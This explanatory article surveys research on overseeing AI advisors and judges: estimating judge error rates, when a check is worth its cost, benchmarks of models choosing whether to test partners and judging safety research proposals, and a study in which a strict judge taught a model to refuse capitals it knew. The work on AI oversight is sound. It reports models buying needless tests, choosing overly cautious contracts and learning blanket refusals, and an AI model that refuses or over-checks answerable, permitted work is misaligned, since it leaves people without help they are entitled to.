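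Narrow limits make the estimate more stable but bias it if they exclude the true rates. The researchers analysed the simplest case, in which the developer fixes both rates at exact values. Slightly wrong values can still improve the estimate when the sample is small, because the gain in stability outweighs the bias. With a large sample they make it worse, because the bias remains however much data the developer collects. When failures are rare, errors in f matter most. At a failure rate of 5%, a one-percentage-point error in f biases the estimate 19 times as much as the same error in d.

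In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that set no such limits. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 23% for toxic comments and just over 30% for unsafe answers. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

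An advisor's verdicts can't fully replace human labels. Without limits on the error rates, even unlimited unlabelled cases reduce the variance of the estimate only by a share equal to the squared correlation between the advisor's verdicts and the true ones. In the example that share is 0.34, so the estimate from 100 labels can be at most about as precise as one from 150 labels without the advisor. The method also handles only yes/no verdicts, and the researchers' theory doesn't cover its use of the same labels both to set the limits and to fit the estimate.

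### What a check is worth

An overseer that knows an advisor's error rate still doesn't know whether a particular piece of advice is wrong. The overseer can often find out by running the code, looking up a source or asking a person, but each of these takes time or other resources.

value of a check = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − its cost

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an answer is bad. Accepting a bad answer results in a loss of 10 units, and rejecting a good one results in a loss of 2. Without a check, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for accepting and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for rejecting, so the overseer should accept.

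Suppose the overseer can run a test that flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. It does best to reject flagged answers and accept the rest. It then loses 2 units on the 9% of cases where the test flags a good answer and 10 units on the 2% where the test misses a bad one. The expected loss is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38 units, which is 0.62 less than without the test, so the test is worth running if running it uses resources worth less than 0.62 units.

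If the chance of a bad answer is only 1%, the same test is worthless. A flag would raise that chance to about 7.5%, but accepting the answer would still be better. Since the overseer would accept the answer with or without a flag, running the test wouldn't reduce the expected loss and could only use up resources.

With these costs, the test can change the decision only when the chance of a bad answer is between about 2.4% and 47%. Above that range the overseer should reject the answer even if the test finds nothing wrong. A check can also be worthwhile for what it reveals about the advisor, but only if that could change a later decision.

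### How well models choose when to check

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether models make such choices well. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. The prompt gives all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

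In one scenario, a partner has a 70% chance of being good at a type of job. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 30%. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good rises to 87.5%. A software change may then alter its ability. That possibility lowers the chance that the partner is good to 72.5%, so it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. Failing that job would cost 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the 3.50 for a backup. If the partner fails at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup is better.

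The table shows how often each model made the best choice at all three stages, then how often it made two common mistakes. The figures for needless tests come from 32 scenarios where the best first move was to test no one.

| Model | All three choices best | Needless tests (of 32) | Needless tests with no possible benefit | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
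| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 |

Formatting problems partly explain some of the low scores, because an unreadable reply counted as an error and ended the scenario. As a result, DeepSeek never reached 82 of its 972 decisions, and Qwen never reached 98.

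The models paid for 108 needless tests. In 61 cases, the test could not have reduced later costs at all. In others, it reduced them by less than its fee. For example, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by only 0.046 on average. In all but one of the 108 cases, the model tested the partner that was certain to stay unchanged. This mistake is understandable because the result will remain valid, but the test is still only worth buying if it is expected to save more than its fee.

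Models also missed chances to learn about a partner from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a route. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860), but it reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right, which reduces the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68.

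In 15 scenarios of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5 made the better long-term choice once and Haiku never did. But in seven related scenarios that offered the information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time. An overseer with several advisors can avoid this loss by recording each advisor's verdict separately, so every case with a known outcome adds to all of their records.

Reacting to evidence in the right direction wasn't enough either. In one comparison, the best choice was to keep a cheap contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based one if the partner failed. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

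Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of each partner's state in 24 scenarios to find out whether they struggled with the probabilities or with the decisions. They compared 396 decisions across the seven models that had the same history and a readable reply both with and without the probabilities. Providing the probabilities corrected 18 wrong decisions but made 10 right ones wrong. For Haiku, it corrected six and made five wrong. Qwen's number of fully correct scenarios rose from 12 to 20, but only two of its corrections came from decisions with readable replies both times, so most of its gain seems to come from better formatting.

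Each model faced each scenario only once, so some of these changes may be random. The scenarios also supply the error rates and costs, which a real overseer would have to estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a model can work out when a check is worthwhile if it is given those figures, but not that it could estimate them itself.

### When there is no answer key

For some judgments, nobody has correct labels. It may take years to learn whether a research proposal was worth pursuing, and rejected proposals may never be tried. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose between AI safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do.

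Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. Each pair's label is one researcher's preference. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

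To estimate how often other experts would agree, they compared the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher. The scores matched the labels 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

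Experts agreed this often only after they had discussed their preferences and the weakly held ones were excluded. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. After discussion, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Neither step helped much alone, since confident preferences before discussion matched 59% of the time and all preferences after discussion matched 49%. Requiring the two-point gap in scores raised agreement further.

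High agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right. Two experts who make independent errors and each pick the better proposal 87% of the time will agree on 77% of pairs. They will also agree on 77% of pairs if a shared misconception leads both to the worse proposal on 30% of pairs and each is independently right 79% of the time on the rest. In the second case, each expert is right on only 55% of pairs, so a model that always picked the better proposal would match the labels 55% of the time and score below Fable 5.

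An overseer therefore can't use such an advisor's agreement with experts to work out how much weight the advisor's vote deserves. The best weight depends on the advisor's accuracy and on the errors it shares with the judge, and the labels measure neither directly. The sample is also small, so Fable 5's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Even if the labels were perfect, the log-odds weight of its vote could be anywhere from 0 (at 50% accuracy) to 0.85 (at 70%). The pairs aren't independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, where experts have weaker preferences.

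Some of the models' weaknesses are easier to identify than their accuracy is to measure. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, agreement rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

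Advice from the researchers had mixed effects. Giving Fable 5 the rubric the researchers used raised its agreement from 46% to 60%. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but lowered Opus 5's agreement from 46% to 35%. Models that saw examples often gave explanations that relied on crude rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Performance on other tasks did not predict these scores well. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to what guessing would produce, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, only a score below about 40% is clearly worse than guessing, so an overseer shouldn't reverse the lowest-scoring model's choices.

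A reader of the online summary of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's agreement with the labels rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by experimental results and found a very different pattern. Models designed a series of experiments on eight research problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. Designing experiments isn't the same as choosing between proposals, so this doesn't show that the experts' preferences in the other benchmark were wrong. But it does show the advantage of waiting for results where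 possible, because the advisor's record then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

An overseer can still check parts of the advice when no results are available. Baig and colleagues used the recorded discussions to find out why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. An overseer could settle both by rereading the proposal or finding the earlier paper. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle some of those. But 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, and someone has to decide what the overseer should value because checking the proposal can't resolve those disagreements.

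### What an undetected error costs

A judge's mistake can be too rare to show up in a labelled sample and still do great harm when the judge's verdicts train another model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors the trained model carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they trained models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The model received a reward of 1 for an answer that the judge accepted, 0 for one that it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

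A judge's errors about single answers rarely carry over to new questions. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model it was training memorised that answer for that question only. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was three points. A judge's knowledge of individual answers also hardly carried over, and led to about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

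Errors about a whole category of questions did spread. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B could name the capitals of 187 former states that weren't in the training data, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. Its 750 training questions included 12 about other former states whose capitals it could also name, and a strict judge rejected its correct answers to 11 of them. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals.

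The judge rated the 11 answers as probably correct, but below the 98% threshold that the researchers had set so that the model would learn to abstain. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. When the researchers prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it could still name 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. When the grader accepted all 12, Llama refused to name 5% of the capitals of former states that it had previously named correctly, compared with 90% when the grader rejected all 12.

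A random sample of 100 training questions would include fewer than two of the 12 on average. Rejecting all 12 changes the judge's accuracy on the training questions by 1.6 percentage points, far less than a sample of that size can detect. The trained model's overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the problem either, because the model abstained less on other kinds of questions. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, since most of the judges rejected the same answers.

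The lasting damage here came from rejecting correct answers, because the rejections were limited to one kind of question. This complicates the view that false positives do the most harm in training. On one dataset, where the answer key itself wrongly rejected answers of all kinds, the models learned to refuse questions in general.

Yue and Vance recommend looking for such patterns before training starts. A developer can collect the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, have the judge score them, and count the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, a person should check those verdicts first. After training, the developer should also count refusals for each kind of question.

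The researchers also tried training without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average this worked as well as training with the answer key, and the models refused only 9–11% of the former-state capitals they had known. But in one of six settings the model was often confidently wrong, and the researchers needed labelled examples to find a better threshold than 20.

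All of these experiments used short factual questions and small models. In another task, about when to refuse requests, the judges' rejections didn't cluster in particular categories, so it is unclear whether the same loss occurs when judges grade longer work such as essays or code.
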